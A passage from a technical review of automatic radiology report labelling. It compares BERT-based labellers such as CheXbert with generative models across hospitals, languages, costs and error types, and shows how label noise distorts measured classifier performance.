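A model can score low at a new hospital because it misreads the reports or because the hospital wants different labels. The original CheXbert test mostly measured misreading, because Smit and colleagues used the same labeling scheme for the Stanford training reports and the Boston test reports.

Yu and colleagues helped to separate the two problems by scoring CheXbert on Boston reports under two labelling schemes, then on reports from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) under the second scheme. The first score below measures detection of findings that are present. The second is the three-status average from the previous section.

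| Reports | Scheme | F1: present findings | F1: three statuses | Uncertain share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 685 | CheXpert | 88.1 | 94.8 | 13% |
| Boston, 350 | MAPLEZ | 80.1 | 66.9 | 18% |
| NIH, 200 | MAPLEZ | 82.6 | 56.9 | 26% |

CheXbert lost 8 points on present findings and 28 on the three statuses when the scheme changed but the hospital didn't. A change of hospital under the same scheme raised its score on present findings by 2.5 points and lowered its score on the three statuses by 10. Differences in definitions therefore seem to have caused more of the loss than unfamiliar wording. The comparison is rough because each row uses a different set of reports, and the NIH reports have more uncertain findings, extra spaces around punctuation, and masks in place of personal details.

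Training on local reports can fix problems caused by differences in wording. Agarwal and colleagues found in London that even unlabelled reports help. But a model can't learn from unlabelled text where a hospital sets the threshold between normal and abnormal. The hospital needs new labels for that, or a rule that converts the old ones.

Old labels can be converted only if they record the distinction that the hospital needs. For example, the "uncertain" label of Irvin and colleagues covers both diagnostic doubt and ambiguous wording, so a hospital that wants only the doubtful diagnoses has to check the original reports.

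If a model scores poorly at a new hospital, a radiologist can find the cause by labeling the same sample of reports twice, once under the model's original labeling rules and once under the hospital's own. If the model scores well only under the original rules, the hospital defines the findings differently. If it scores badly under both, it is extracting findings incorrectly.

### A brain MRI labeller at two hospitals

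Wood and colleagues built their labeller on BioBERT. An earlier paper, *Automated Labelling using an Attention model for Radiology reports of MRI scans* (2020), introduced it as ALARM. CheXbert classifies a report from the vector of the CLS token, but ALARM combines the vectors of all the tokens:

r = Σ_i a_i h_i.

Here h_i is BioBERT's final vector for token i, and a_i is a weight from an extra attention layer. A small network with one hidden layer turns r into the probability of an abnormality. Training adjusts BioBERT, the attention layer and this network together.

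The weights also help users investigate mistakes. In one abnormal report that the model missed, the largest weights were on repeated uses of "normal intracranial appearances". The radiologist who wrote the report had considered the finding unimportant, but the labelling team had chosen to count it.

The researchers trained eight models, one to tell normal from abnormal reports and one for each of seven types of abnormality. They first set aside the patients in the image test, then trained each model on 60% of the remaining labelled reports, about 1,640 for the normal-or-abnormal model and 1,130 for masses. The table gives average results over ten random divisions of the data, scored against neuroradiologists' labels of the reports.

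| Model | AUC at King's | Sensitivity | Specificity | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal | 0.991 | 96.5% | 95.3% | AUC differed by 0.001 |
| Acute stroke | 0.989 | 95.3% | 96.6% | Not tested |
| Mass | 0.977 | 93.3% | 92.8% | Not tested |
| Encephalomalacia | 0.977 | 91.2% | 91.3% | Not tested |
| Small vessel disease | 0.972 | 91.7% | 93.7% | Not tested |
| White matter inflammation | 0.972 | 90.1% | 92.2% | Not tested |
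| Atrophy | 0.970 | 91.1% | 89.1% | Not tested |
| Vascular | 0.956 | 90.1% | 88.4% | Not tested |

The second hospital, Guy's and St Thomas', supplied 500 reports. The tiny change in AUC is good evidence that the normal-or-abnormal model could handle another London hospital's wording. The researchers applied the same labelling rules at both hospitals, so the result doesn't show how well the model would work with different definitions of normal and abnormal.

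AUC also doesn't depend on the cut-off between "normal" and "abnormal". If every predicted probability of an abnormality were higher at the new hospital, the AUC could stay the same while the old cut-off produced many false alarms. Balanced accuracy, which depends on the cut-off, fell from 96.3% to 93.6% between the same two hospitals for the best unadapted model in the study by Agarwal and colleagues.

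More detailed labels may transfer less well. RadGraph's relation scores were lower at Stanford than in Boston, although the radiologists also agreed less there.

*Understanding the performance and reliability of NLP tools* compares four unmodified tools on Scottish brain scan reports. One of them, ALARM+, builds on the ALARM design. Another, EdIE-R, has an advantage because the reference labels follow a scheme that researchers had developed alongside it.

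### Six systems on children's reports

Hegde and colleagues ran six systems on the children's chest X-ray reports, which dated from 2015 to 2020. Two were CheXbert and the rule-based CheXpert labeller, and the others were commercial products from Amazon, Google, Microsoft (Azure) and John Snow Labs, whose Spark NLP uses BERT-based radiology models. The commercial products mark medical terms rather than CheXpert categories, so the researchers wrote search patterns to assign the terms to 12 of the categories and "No Finding".

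Agreement among the six systems (Fleiss' kappa) averaged 0.68 over all reports. It fell to 0.35 when the researchers excluded, for each finding, the reports in which all six systems had left it blank. Agreement was highest for pleural effusion (0.89, then 0.59) and lowest for enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest (0.25, then 0.05). The first average includes agreement on findings that the reports never mentioned. The second is harsh because it excludes reports in which all six systems left the finding blank but keeps those in which five left it blank and one did not.

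The researchers used the six systems' majority vote as the reference label, or "uncertain" where there was no majority. No radiologist labelled these reports. The last column below shows how often each commercial product marked a term in the impression as uncertain.

| System | Matched the consensus | Terms marked uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Spark NLP | 76% | 32.6% |
| Azure | 69% | 27.9% |
| Google | 63% | 17.2% |
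| CheXbert | 56% | – |
| CheXpert rules | 56% | – |
| Amazon | 50% | 1.4% |

These percentages measure agreement with the majority vote, not accuracy. For example, one report included the phrase "No appreciable pneumothorax on the left." According to the paper's table of examples, Azure marked pneumothorax as negative, Spark NLP marked it as positive, and the other four, including CheXbert, marked it as uncertain. Because the majority vote is "uncertain", Azure's correct answer counts as an error and CheXbert's wrong answer counts as correct.

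The rule for ties distorts the scores further. If three systems choose "positive" and three choose "negative", the consensus is "uncertain" and all six are marked wrong. This must have happened for consolidation, because the six scores average 14%, and they would average at least one in six, or 17%, if at least one system had matched the consensus on each scored report. The rule also favours systems that often answer "uncertain", and the four commercial products rank in the same order in both columns of the table.

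The six votes are also not independent. CheXbert learned partly from the CheXpert rules, and the two scored within six points of each other in every category. The four commercial products shared the researchers' search patterns, which included phrases from this hospital's reports. These products account for four of the six votes, so a mistake in the patterns could make the majority wrong even when both chest X-ray labellers are right.

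The choice of system affects the results. For pneumonia, Spark NLP matched the consensus on 76% of reports and CheXbert on 34%. If both scores cover the same reports, the two systems gave different answers on at least 42% of them. Wherever they differed, at least one was wrong under any single definition of the labels. A hospital counting children with pneumonia could therefore get very different totals from the two systems.

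The study can't show whether children's reports are harder than adults', because the researchers didn't run the six systems on adult reports. *Neural classification of Norwegian radiology reports* describes older neural networks and a simpler classifier that were trained on children's CT reports and also tested on adults' reports. They had an F1 of up to 0.93 on other children's reports and about 0.91 on adults' CT and X-ray reports. The drop was small, but the models only had to decide whether a report described anything abnormal.

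### German: retraining instead of translating

A hospital that doesn't write its reports in English could translate them for an English labeller or train a labeller in its own language. Wollek, Haitzer and colleagues (2023) trained a German labeller in *Automated Labeling of German Chest X-Ray Radiology Reports using Deep Learning*. They added the 14 CheXpert output layers to a BERT model pretrained on general German text. They didn't test translation, so the study doesn't show which option works better.

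The first training labels came from the rules in *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023). Its developers couldn't reuse the CheXpert rules unchanged because those rules depend on English grammar. They adapted a German version of NegEx to handle general negating words such as "nicht" and "kein". They also wrote separate lists of positive, negative and uncertain phrases for each finding, because German radiologists often deny a finding without using a general negating word.

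Wollek and colleagues had 66,071 reports with rule-based labels and 1,091 that a first-year radiology resident had labelled by hand. They tested on 78 of the hand-labelled reports. The table gives average F1.

| Training labels | Any mention | Negation | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the rules themselves) | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 810 by hand | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 60,071 from the rules | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
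| Rules, then 203 by hand | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Rules, then 810 by hand | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The paper's abstract gives the rules a score of 0.51 on negation, but the results section gives 0.82 twice, so the abstract probably repeats the uncertainty score by mistake.

Training on 203 hand-labelled reports, with another 51 used to choose the best version, produced most of the improvement on mentions and negation. The gain on uncertainty is doubtful. The BERT average leaves out oedema and lung opacity, although the test set has five reports where oedema is uncertain and six where lung opacity is. The model probably never labelled either finding as uncertain. If both are scored as zero, its average drops from 0.61 to 0.50, about the same as the average for the rules.

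The team also had 6,434 X-rays with reports and expert labels for pneumothorax. On these reports, BERT had a sensitivity of 97.2% and a specificity of 99.5%, compared with 99.7% and 99.1% for the rules. The rules already worked well for this finding, and BERT missed more cases but raised fewer false alarms.

Another German project suggests that the value of rule-based labels depends on the quality of the rules. *Transformer-based structuring of free-text radiology report databases* gives an F1 of 75.1% for the rules and 75.2% for a BERT model trained on their output. Training on hand-labelled reports instead raised the model's F1 to 95.5%, and adding the rule-based labels did not improve it further. The team labelled 18,000 reports by hand, which took 197 hours, or about 39 seconds each.

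### Training on invented Japanese reports

Kikuchi and colleagues used no patients' reports for training. Instead, they had GPT-4.1 write 3,104 Japanese radiology reports and a smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, label each sentence as background, a positive finding, a negative finding or a continuation of the previous sentence. Radiologists labelled both test sets, one of 100 invented reports and one of the 280 real reports from seven institutions.

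The researchers trained five small generative models and three encoder models: a general Japanese BERT, a medical RoBERTa (JMedRoBERTa) and a Japanese ModernBERT. The table shows the encoder models' scores, first on invented reports and then on real ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall: positive findings | Precision: positive findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.944 → 0.788 | 0.960 → 0.716 | 0.939 → 0.897 |
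| JMedRoBERTa | 0.938 → 0.799 | 0.925 → 0.709 | 0.941 → 0.932 |
| ModernBERT | 0.948 → 0.801 | 0.951 → 0.722 | 0.951 → 0.917 |

The generative models' accuracy fell by about as much, to between 0.783 and 0.813, so the training data are a more likely cause of the drop than the type of model. Positive findings made up 22% of the sentences in the invented reports but 43% in the real ones, and the invented sentences were much longer. BERT's accuracy ranged from 0.712 at one institution to 0.844 at another, so the average for real reports doesn't reliably predict accuracy at any one hospital.

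Kikuchi and colleagues emphasise that precision for positive findings stayed high in the real reports. For BERT, this is partly because positive findings were about twice as common there as in the invented test set. BERT's published scores imply that it wrongly marked about 1.6% of the other sentences as positive findings in the invented reports and 6.1% in the real ones. If positive findings had been as rare in the real reports as in the invented ones, its precision would have been about 75%.

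These results don't show how well the models would label individual findings, because a sentence that affirms a liver cyst and denies a kidney cyst counts as positive. Differences in both wording and definitions may have contributed to the drop. GPT-4.1-mini's labels matched the radiologists' on 94% of the invented sentences, but it may apply the definitions differently in real reports, for example when a sentence lists possible diagnoses for a finding already described.

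### Patients' age, sex and ethnicity

There is little evidence on whether BERT labellers make more errors for some groups of patients than for others. None of the studies described so far gives CheXbert's error rate by sex, age or ethnicity. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of labeller.

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), a radiologist checked 1,200 Boston reports that the rule-based CheXpert labeller had marked "No Finding". Only 64.1% of them described no abnormality. This share didn't differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40.

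The labels for older patients are less reliable, but this doesn't prove that the rules work less well on their reports. The share measures precision, which would also be lower if fewer of those reports were normal.

*Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* covers the CheXpert rules, GPT-4 and two other tools, none of them a BERT model. The researchers tested them on 692 Boston reports, balanced by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and on 3,665 reports from Indiana University. According to AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays*, overall accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 94.3%, but the tools did poorly on reports for patients over 80.

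CheXbert may have inherited some of this weakness from the rules, although training on radiologists' labels may have removed some of it. On the original Boston test, its F1 for "No Finding" was 0.640, against 0.543 for the rules, but the scores aren't broken down by age. A hospital can check for the weakness by scoring a labeller separately for each age group, with enough older patients for a stable result.

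### Change over time

An unchanged labeller can become less accurate as radiologists adopt new templates and terms and as new diseases appear. For example, the phrase "COVID-19 pneumonia" does not appear in training reports written before 2020.

Most evaluations can't detect such a decline because they divide the reports at random, so the test reports come from the same years as the training reports. *Time Matters* (2024) criticises this practice for biomedical language models. Its experiments, which aren't specific to radiology, show that changes in the data over time affect performance. Wood and colleagues had brain MRI reports from 2008 to 2019 but also divided them at random, by patient.

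*Accurate and Reliable Classification of Unstructured Reports on Their Diagnostic Goal*, a Dutch study, tested a BERT model that sorts the radiology reports of patients with multiple sclerosis by the purpose of the scan. The model performed similarly in a prospective test on reports collected after development. That is encouraging, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies did about as well, so the task may depend on a few stable words. Whether a model that labels individual findings stays accurate for years is still largely untested. A hospital with dated reports can test this by training on the earlier years and scoring the model on the most recent one.

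## Are generative language models more reliable at this task?

Some generative models are more reliable, but a model's size and training matter more than whether it is generative. On the same reports, the best generative models have matched or beaten BERT-type labellers, while smaller ones have often done worse. Most published comparisons use generative models released between 2022 and 2025, so they may understate what current models can do. The Chi Mei study, published by Weng and colleagues in October 2026, tested a newer model, GPT-5.3 Chat, which scored slightly below encoder models trained on plenty of doctors' labels.

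### Fine-tuning both kinds of model

In *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, Abdullah and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small generative model Alibaba released in February 2024, to assign the CheXpert labels. It has about 464 million parameters, roughly four times as many as the BERT model in CheXbert. They tested it on the same 687 Boston reports as the original CheXbert study. The table shows F1 averaged over the 14 categories.

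| Labeller | Positive and negative | Uncertain | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, fine-tuned | 0.871 | 0.963 | 0.901 |
| CheXbert | 0.873 | 0.968 | 0.905 |
| CheXpert rules | 0.852 | 0.954 | 0.886 |

Abdullah and Kim define separate tasks for positive, negative and uncertain labels but publish only the first and last columns. The uncertain column can be calculated from those two, since the overall score appears to be the average of the three tasks.

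The high scores for uncertain labels don't show that the models handle hedged wording well. "No Finding" can never be uncertain, yet all three programs score 1.00 for it on the uncertain-label task. The formula therefore seems to count every report that correctly lacks a label as a success, and most reports lack any given label. This would also explain why CheXbert scores 0.905 here but only 0.798 in the study by Smit and colleagues.

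Qwen's scores did not differ significantly from CheXbert's (P = 0.14) but were significantly higher than those of the rules (P = 0.005) in a Wilcoxon test, which compares paired scores. With only 14 pairs of category scores, the test could easily miss a real difference. Qwen scored lower than CheXbert in 11 of the 14 categories and clearly higher only for support devices and enlarged cardiomediastinum.

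The training data make the result harder to interpret. The released CheXbert may have been trained on some of the test reports, which would give it an advantage. The paper's abstract describes Qwen's training labels as expert labels, but the methods section seems to refer to the labels supplied with MIMIC-CXR, which come from the CheXpert rules.

Qwen can process 32,000 tokens of text and BERT only 512, but chest X-ray impressions almost never exceed BERT's limit. Abdullah and Kim argue that the larger capacity makes Qwen better suited to the task, though their experiment didn't show this. Qwen's scores fell when they lengthened the input with similar reports from other patients, a drop they attribute to the poor relevance of the added text.

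A generative model did perform better on breast imaging reports. In *Extracting structured data from unstructured breast imaging reports with transformer-based models*, Carrilero-Mardones, Pérez-Martín and colleagues (2026) used 286 Spanish reports from two Madrid hospitals, translated into English. They fine-tuned each model on 216 reports and tested it on the other 70. The models had to fill in 19 items, such as tumour shape and the BI-RADS category, a standard grade of suspicion for cancer.

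BioGPT, a generative model from 2022, had an average accuracy of 96.1%, against 93.8% for BioMedBERT, the best encoder (p = 0.012). ClinicalT5, another text-generating model from 2022, scored lower than both, at 91.4%. In cross-validation on the 216 training reports, BioGPT scored 95.1% and BioMedBERT 94.8%, and the difference was not significant.

The published percentages imply that BioGPT made 28 errors among 1,021 answers on the test reports, 15 fewer than BioMedBERT's 43. For tumour shape, the gap between 88% and 72% is four reports.

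How the researchers set up BERT mattered much more. When each item had its own output layer, as in CheXbert, BioMedBERT's cross-validation accuracy was 83.7%, lower than the 87.0% of a simple word-count model. It rose to about 94% when the input included a question naming the item and all items shared one output layer. A team with only a few hundred labelled reports should therefore try this setup before concluding it needs a generative model.

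### Reinforcement learning

Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024, beat the encoder ClinicalBERT by a wider margin on chest X-ray reports. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama to list which of 13 CheXpert categories a report describes as present. They trained two other generative models from 2024, Qwen2.5 3B and Phi-3 Mini, in the same way. All the models, including ClinicalBERT, were trained on the same 2,000 Boston reports, which GPT-4o had labeled.

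The generative models first went through ordinary fine-tuning on the labels. In the reinforcement learning that followed, each model wrote several answers to the same report, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score was

reward = 0.8 × (precision + recall) / 2 + 0.2 × format.

The format score was zero if the model gave no explanation or just repeated its list of diseases. In the final tests, each generative model answered five times and a majority vote decided the labels. The table shows F1 pooled over all categories and measured against human labels. MIDRC is a US collection of medical images and reports.

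| Model | Boston, 100 reports | NIH, 50 reports | MIDRC, 50 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.826 | 0.862 | 0.967 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.729 | 0.824 | 0.661 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.712 | 0.689 | 0.535 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.730 | 0.723 | 0.824 |

Llama outperformed ClinicalBERT on all three test sets, but Phi-3 did worse than ClinicalBERT on all three, and Qwen did clearly better only on the NIH reports. The test sets are small, and on the Boston reports the 95% intervals for Llama (0.775 to 0.871) and ClinicalBERT (0.683 to 0.783) overlap slightly.

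On the NIH reports, ClinicalBERT missed more findings than Llama, with a recall of 57.5% against 85.5%, but its precision was higher, at 97.2% against 87.0%. An encoder such as ClinicalBERT returns a probability for each finding, so a user can lower the cut-off for "present" to catch more findings, though this also produces more false alarms. With precision this high, a lower cut-off might have raised ClinicalBERT's F1, but the published scores cover only one cut-off.

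### Working from instructions alone

A generative model can extract findings reliably without training labels only if it is capable enough. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.225 on the Boston reports of Wei and colleagues, and Phi-3 had 0.428. GPT-4o, a much larger model from May 2024, reached 0.826 from instructions alone.

*Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up* (Park, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared prompted models with encoders on a harder task. An incidentaloma is a lesion found by chance on a scan done for another reason. The models had to decide whether a report described no incidentaloma, a harmless one or one that needed follow-up, for each of six organs and for the rest of the body. The encoders were trained on 280 reports from the University of Washington's hospitals, and the test set had 80. The table shows F1 for the two kinds of incidentaloma.

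| Model | Harmless | Needs follow-up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b, told each lesion's organ | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o, told each lesion's organ | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, not told | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| ModernBERT | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| One annotator against the other | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

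GPT-OSS-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and hospitals can run themselves, beat both encoders by a statistically significant margin. However, the generative models received the whole report, while the encoders received only the lesion, its organ and up to 100 characters of neighbouring text.

The encoder's 100-character window is a serious handicap on this task, because whether a lung nodule is incidental depends on why the doctor ordered the scan, and the report usually gives that reason in a different section. Park and colleagues chose this window because it worked best on their validation reports, but they had too few training examples to show how an encoder would perform with the whole report and more labels. The result is good evidence for using prompted models when labels are scarce, but only weak evidence that encoders can't do the task.

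The encoders also raised fewer false alarms than GPT-OSS-20b. Because most organs had no incidentaloma, this gave them a higher overall accuracy, 95% against 94%. In 26 of its 33 errors, GPT-OSS-20b flagged an incidentaloma that the annotators had not recorded. It missed or underrated 5 of the 29 incidentalomas that needed follow-up.

In *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, a Basel study published in August 2026, Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues instructed five models to extract data from 300 German cancer reports. The models, which dated from December 2024 to August 2025, ran on the hospital's own computers. The best, gpt-oss:120b, was 97.6% accurate in identifying whether each body region had metastases, compared with 98.4% for human coders.

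About 93% of the correct answers were "absent", which makes that near-tie less impressive. gpt-oss:120b had an F1 score of 81.8%, compared with 89.1% for the humans. It was also less accurate than the humans at judging how the cancer had responded to treatment (78.3% against 86.0%). The scoring somewhat favours the humans, because any answer both coders agreed on became the reference.

Passweg and colleagues didn't test an encoder. The BERT model of Elbatarny and colleagues did much better on a similar task, but it had learned from labelled examples how one hospital used the response categories. Written instructions may not convey such local habits, which may partly explain why the Basel models did worse.

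### Different kinds of error

An encoder chooses its answers from a fixed list, which prevents unreadable answers and invented diseases. However, adding a finding to the list requires more labelling and training, and the encoder can be forced into a wrong answer if the list has no suitable option. Carrilero-Mardones and colleagues added "unknown" as an option for items such as tumour shape, because a model trained only to choose between shapes would name one even when the radiologist hadn't described it.

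Generative models can fail at this task because they don't follow the instructions. MedAlpaca, a version of Llama for medical questions, followed them so poorly before training that its F1 on the Boston reports was 0.033. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, its F1 was about 0.85. Untrained models can also give different answers for the same report. Over five runs on the same 100 reports, Llama 3.1 8B's F1 ranged from 0.043 to 0.352, although Wei and colleagues had set the randomness of its answers very low. After training, the range was 0.727 to 0.760.

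Software can enforce the format of a model's answers. Fink and colleagues required every model in their study of pulmonary embolism reports to fill in a form with fixed field names and data types. This prevents most malformed answers, but a model can still enter an invented value. The most common remaining error in their study was the language model entering a specific value where radiologists had judged the entry impossible to resolve.

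Some scoring methods don't count invented text. At Chi Mei, the scoring program discarded any text the generative models added while removing denials from a report, so GPT-5.3 Chat's F1 measures only what it deleted. A hospital that displayed the returned text would need to check for additions separately.

Prompt wording is another source of error for generative models, one that encoders don't have unless their input includes a question. In the King's College London study, small changes to the prompt lowered Llama's score by up to 2.3 points. The best prompt can also differ between models. Passweg and colleagues found that asking for written reasoning before the final answer helped four of their models, but gpt-oss:120b did better when it answered directly.

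Given the same task, one model can also report more false findings while another misses more real ones. In Basel, 90.6% of the metastases that gpt-oss:120b reported were real, compared with 64.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, but Llama missed fewer. A hospital that switches generative models may therefore see its counts change even if the number of real findings stays the same.

Generative models can explain their labels, which makes the labels easier to check, but fine-tuning can remove this ability. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B listed diseases without explanation. Reinforcement learning partly restored the explanations, which then mentioned 65% of the diseases in the Boston reference labels. That percentage doesn't measure whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

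### What the labels cost

Encoders cost very little to run. Weng and colleagues put the cost of processing their 1,200 test reports at US$0.01 with the encoder ALBERT and US$21.80 with GPT-5.3 Chat. At those rates, a million reports would cost roughly US$10 with ALBERT and US$18,000 with GPT-5.3 Chat.

Part of the cost difference comes from the task. GPT-5.3 Chat had to return almost the whole report, with a reason for each deletion, and OpenAI charged eight times as much for output as for new input (US$14.00 against US$1.75 per million tokens). A hospital that asked only for a short list of labels would pay less per report.

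The one-cent figure for ALBERT excludes the cost of its training labels. Using GPT-5.3 Chat instead of a doctor to label the 4,200 training reports saved an estimated 63 to 126 hours of expert work. The lower figure assumes that an annotator becomes twice as fast with practice. At 1.8 cents per report, the model's labels cost about US$76. Weng and colleagues calculate that a doctor's labels would have cost more at any wage above US$0.64 to US$1.50 an hour, depending on the assumptions. These estimates account for prompt-writing time, which the researchers later reconstructed from their logs.

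Labelling by hand is therefore hard to justify on price, though it produced more accurate encoders at Chi Mei. A team that uses automatic labels still needs doctors to label some reports to test the result.

A generative model that runs inside the hospital avoids per-report charges and keeps patients' data on site, but it needs suitable hardware. Fink and colleagues used a graphics card with 48 GB of memory and put the price of such cards at several thousand to more than ten thousand US dollars. Generative models can also be slower than BERT models. On one breast report, BioGPT took 9.6 seconds to fill in the categories and extract passages of text, compared with 3.1 seconds for BioMedBERT.

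### Distillation

Distillation combines the generative model's independence from hand-made labels with the encoder's low running cost.

1. The team writes instructions and refines them on a small set of reports labelled by hand.
2. A large generative model, the teacher, labels a few thousand reports.
3. A smaller model, the student, trains on those labels.
4. The team tests the student on separate reports that doctors have labelled.

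At Chi Mei, distillation slightly reduced the encoders' accuracy, and the choice of teacher model made little difference. A hospital could therefore use a teacher that runs locally, such as Gemma 4, without sending its reports outside.

Wei and colleagues trained all their models on labels generated by GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B scored the same as GPT-4o on the Boston reports (0.826) and higher on the MIDRC reports (0.967 versus about 0.795), where GPT-4o had detected nearly every abnormality but a third of its labels were wrong. ClinicalBERT, trained on the same labels, scored well below GPT-4o on the Boston reports.

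Distillation saves money only if the hospital has enough reports left to label. If the teacher has to label 4,200 reports for training, a hospital with only 1,000 more to process would spend less by having the teacher label those too. For a hospital with a million more, the training labels would cost little compared with having the teacher label every report.

### Rules first, language model second

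A hybrid system sends only difficult cases to the expensive generative model. In Fink and colleagues' system, rules accepted an entry if it exactly matched a value permitted by the report template and was consistent with the rest of the report. The rules flagged all other entries, which occurred in 420 of the 2,923 reports, and the generative model filled in only the flagged entries.

| Method | F1 | Time for all reports |
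|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.92 | 32.2 hours |
| Rules alone | 0.81 | About zero |
| Language model alone, median of 22 | 0.95 | 6.7 hours |
| Rules, then language model, median of 22 | 0.99 | 1.0 hour |

The best models did nearly as well on their own as the hybrid did. Falcon3-10b (December 2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025) both scored 0.98, while the weakest, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.65. The choice of model mattered less in the hybrid because the rules supplied about 98% of the entries.

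The hybrid's reduction in language model calls is more certain than its gain in accuracy. The hybrid needed 85.6% fewer calls because 85.6% of the reports had no flagged entry. The gain in accuracy is partly due to the reference standard, which counted the rules' accepted entries as correct. The study didn't include a BERT model.

This arrangement works only if the first program detects its own failures. Exact matching does this well for a template, but the CheXpert rules assign a label even in cases they don't cover, without marking it as doubtful.

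For free text, an encoder's probabilities could take over the job of flagging. If c_e and c_g are the costs per report of the encoder and the generative model, and the hospital forwards a share q of the reports, the average cost is

c = c_e + q c_g.

Forwarding 14.4% of reports at the Chi Mei prices would cost about a quarter of a cent per report. A hospital would have to test this first, because mistakes the encoder makes with high confidence would never reach the second model.

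Park and colleagues combined the two kinds of model in other ways. They first used a BERT-based program to mark the lesions in each report, because it was much better at finding them than GPT-4o with one worked example (F1 0.884 against 0.529, counting partial matches). They also took a vote across four generative setups and two encoders for each answer. This raised the average F1 for incidentalomas from 0.79 to about 0.86, but it requires running every model on every report.

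### Which to choose

An encoder suits a hospital or research group that has a stable list of findings, a large archive and at least several hundred labelled reports. It is also the better choice when users need the exact words that describe a finding, or want to set their own balance between missed findings and false alarms. CheXbert already extracts the CheXpert labels from English chest X-ray reports, and none of these studies shows a clear reason to replace it with a small generative model.

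A generative model is more practical for a new question, a list of findings that keeps changing or a few thousand reports that a team will label only once. It also suits questions whose answer depends on several parts of the report, such as whether a lesion is incidental. The team should use a large enough model, require a fixed answer format and record the exact version and prompt. The team still needs labelled reports to write and test the prompt. Passweg and colleagues used 100 reports to refine their prompts and 300 others to test them.

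Distillation makes sense for a large archive without labels if a small loss of accuracy is acceptable. Where radiologists already fill in a template, rules can handle most entries, and only the rest need a language model.

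## What harm do labelling errors cause, and how can users find them?

The harm from a wrong label depends on how the hospital uses it. If a labeller marks a pneumothorax as present when the report rules it out, an alert system may interrupt a doctor unnecessarily. In a test of an image classifier, the same error causes a correct result to be scored as wrong. Overall accuracy predicts neither problem well, so users have to look for the errors that matter in their own system.

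### False alarms and hidden findings

Hospitals highlight important findings because many doctors don't read the whole report. Weng and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 55.7% of clinicians read reports thoroughly from start to finish. They also cite a finding that more than 30% had made preventable errors because they had not read a report carefully.

At Chi Mei Hospital, about three-quarters of the mentions of pneumothorax were denials or irrelevant speculation. Suppose a hospital's reports mention pneumothorax 100 times a week, and 24 of those mentions are real findings. If every mention triggers an alert, doctors get 76 false alarms. A filter that removes 95% of the false alarms leaves about 4, but one that removes 70% leaves about 23, nearly as many as the real ones. Weng and colleagues warn that too many false alarms lead doctors to respond late or ignore alerts. They tested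 their filter on stored reports, so they did not measure whether it changed what doctors did.

Wrongly hidden findings are harder to notice than false highlights. If the filter hides 2% of real findings, the hospital loses about one highlight every two weeks. When the system highlights a pneumothorax that the report rules out, a doctor can see the mistake and may complain. Nobody complains about a missing highlight, so the hospital will find these errors only if someone reads a sample of the reports the system didn't highlight.

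### A flawless classifier that seems to miss most cases

Hospitals that test an image classifier on thousands of their own scans often take the correct answers from the radiology reports. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated how labelling errors distort such a test. They created 10,000 artificial cases, gave a simulated labeller a sensitivity and specificity of between 90% and 100%, and used its labels to score classifiers whose true performance they knew.

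The effect is easiest to follow for a classifier that never makes a mistake. Among the patients with positive labels, it flags only those who really have the disease. Its measured sensitivity is therefore

correct positive labels / all positive labels,

which is the labeller's precision. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients have the disease, and the labeller finds all of them but has a specificity of 90%. It also marks 900 healthy patients as positive. The classifier agrees with 1,000 of the 1,900 positive labels, so its measured sensitivity is 53%. The paper's abstract links this figure to a specificity of 95%, but its results section gives 90%, which fits the arithmetic.

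The table shows the measured sensitivity of a flawless classifier when the labeller misses nothing.

| Labeller's specificity | 2% have the disease | 10% have it | 30% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | 53% | 81% |
| 95% | 29% | 69% | 90% |
| 99% | 67% | 92% | 98% |

When a disease is rare, a labeller that misses some cases barely changes measured specificity, because nearly all its negative labels are still right. But if 90% of patients have the disease, a labeller that misses 10% of cases gets nearly half its negative labels wrong, which lowers a flawless classifier's measured specificity to 53%.

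For a classifier that makes mistakes of its own, with true sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, the measured sensitivity is

PPV × Se + (1 − PPV) × (1 − Sp),

where PPV is the labeller's precision. This assumes that the classifier and the labeller make their mistakes independently. Wrong labels also shrink the differences between classifiers. In the earlier pneumonia example, where only 32% of positive labels were right, a classifier that truly finds 10 points more of the cases would appear to find only about 3 points more. A hospital comparing two products could easily put that down to chance.

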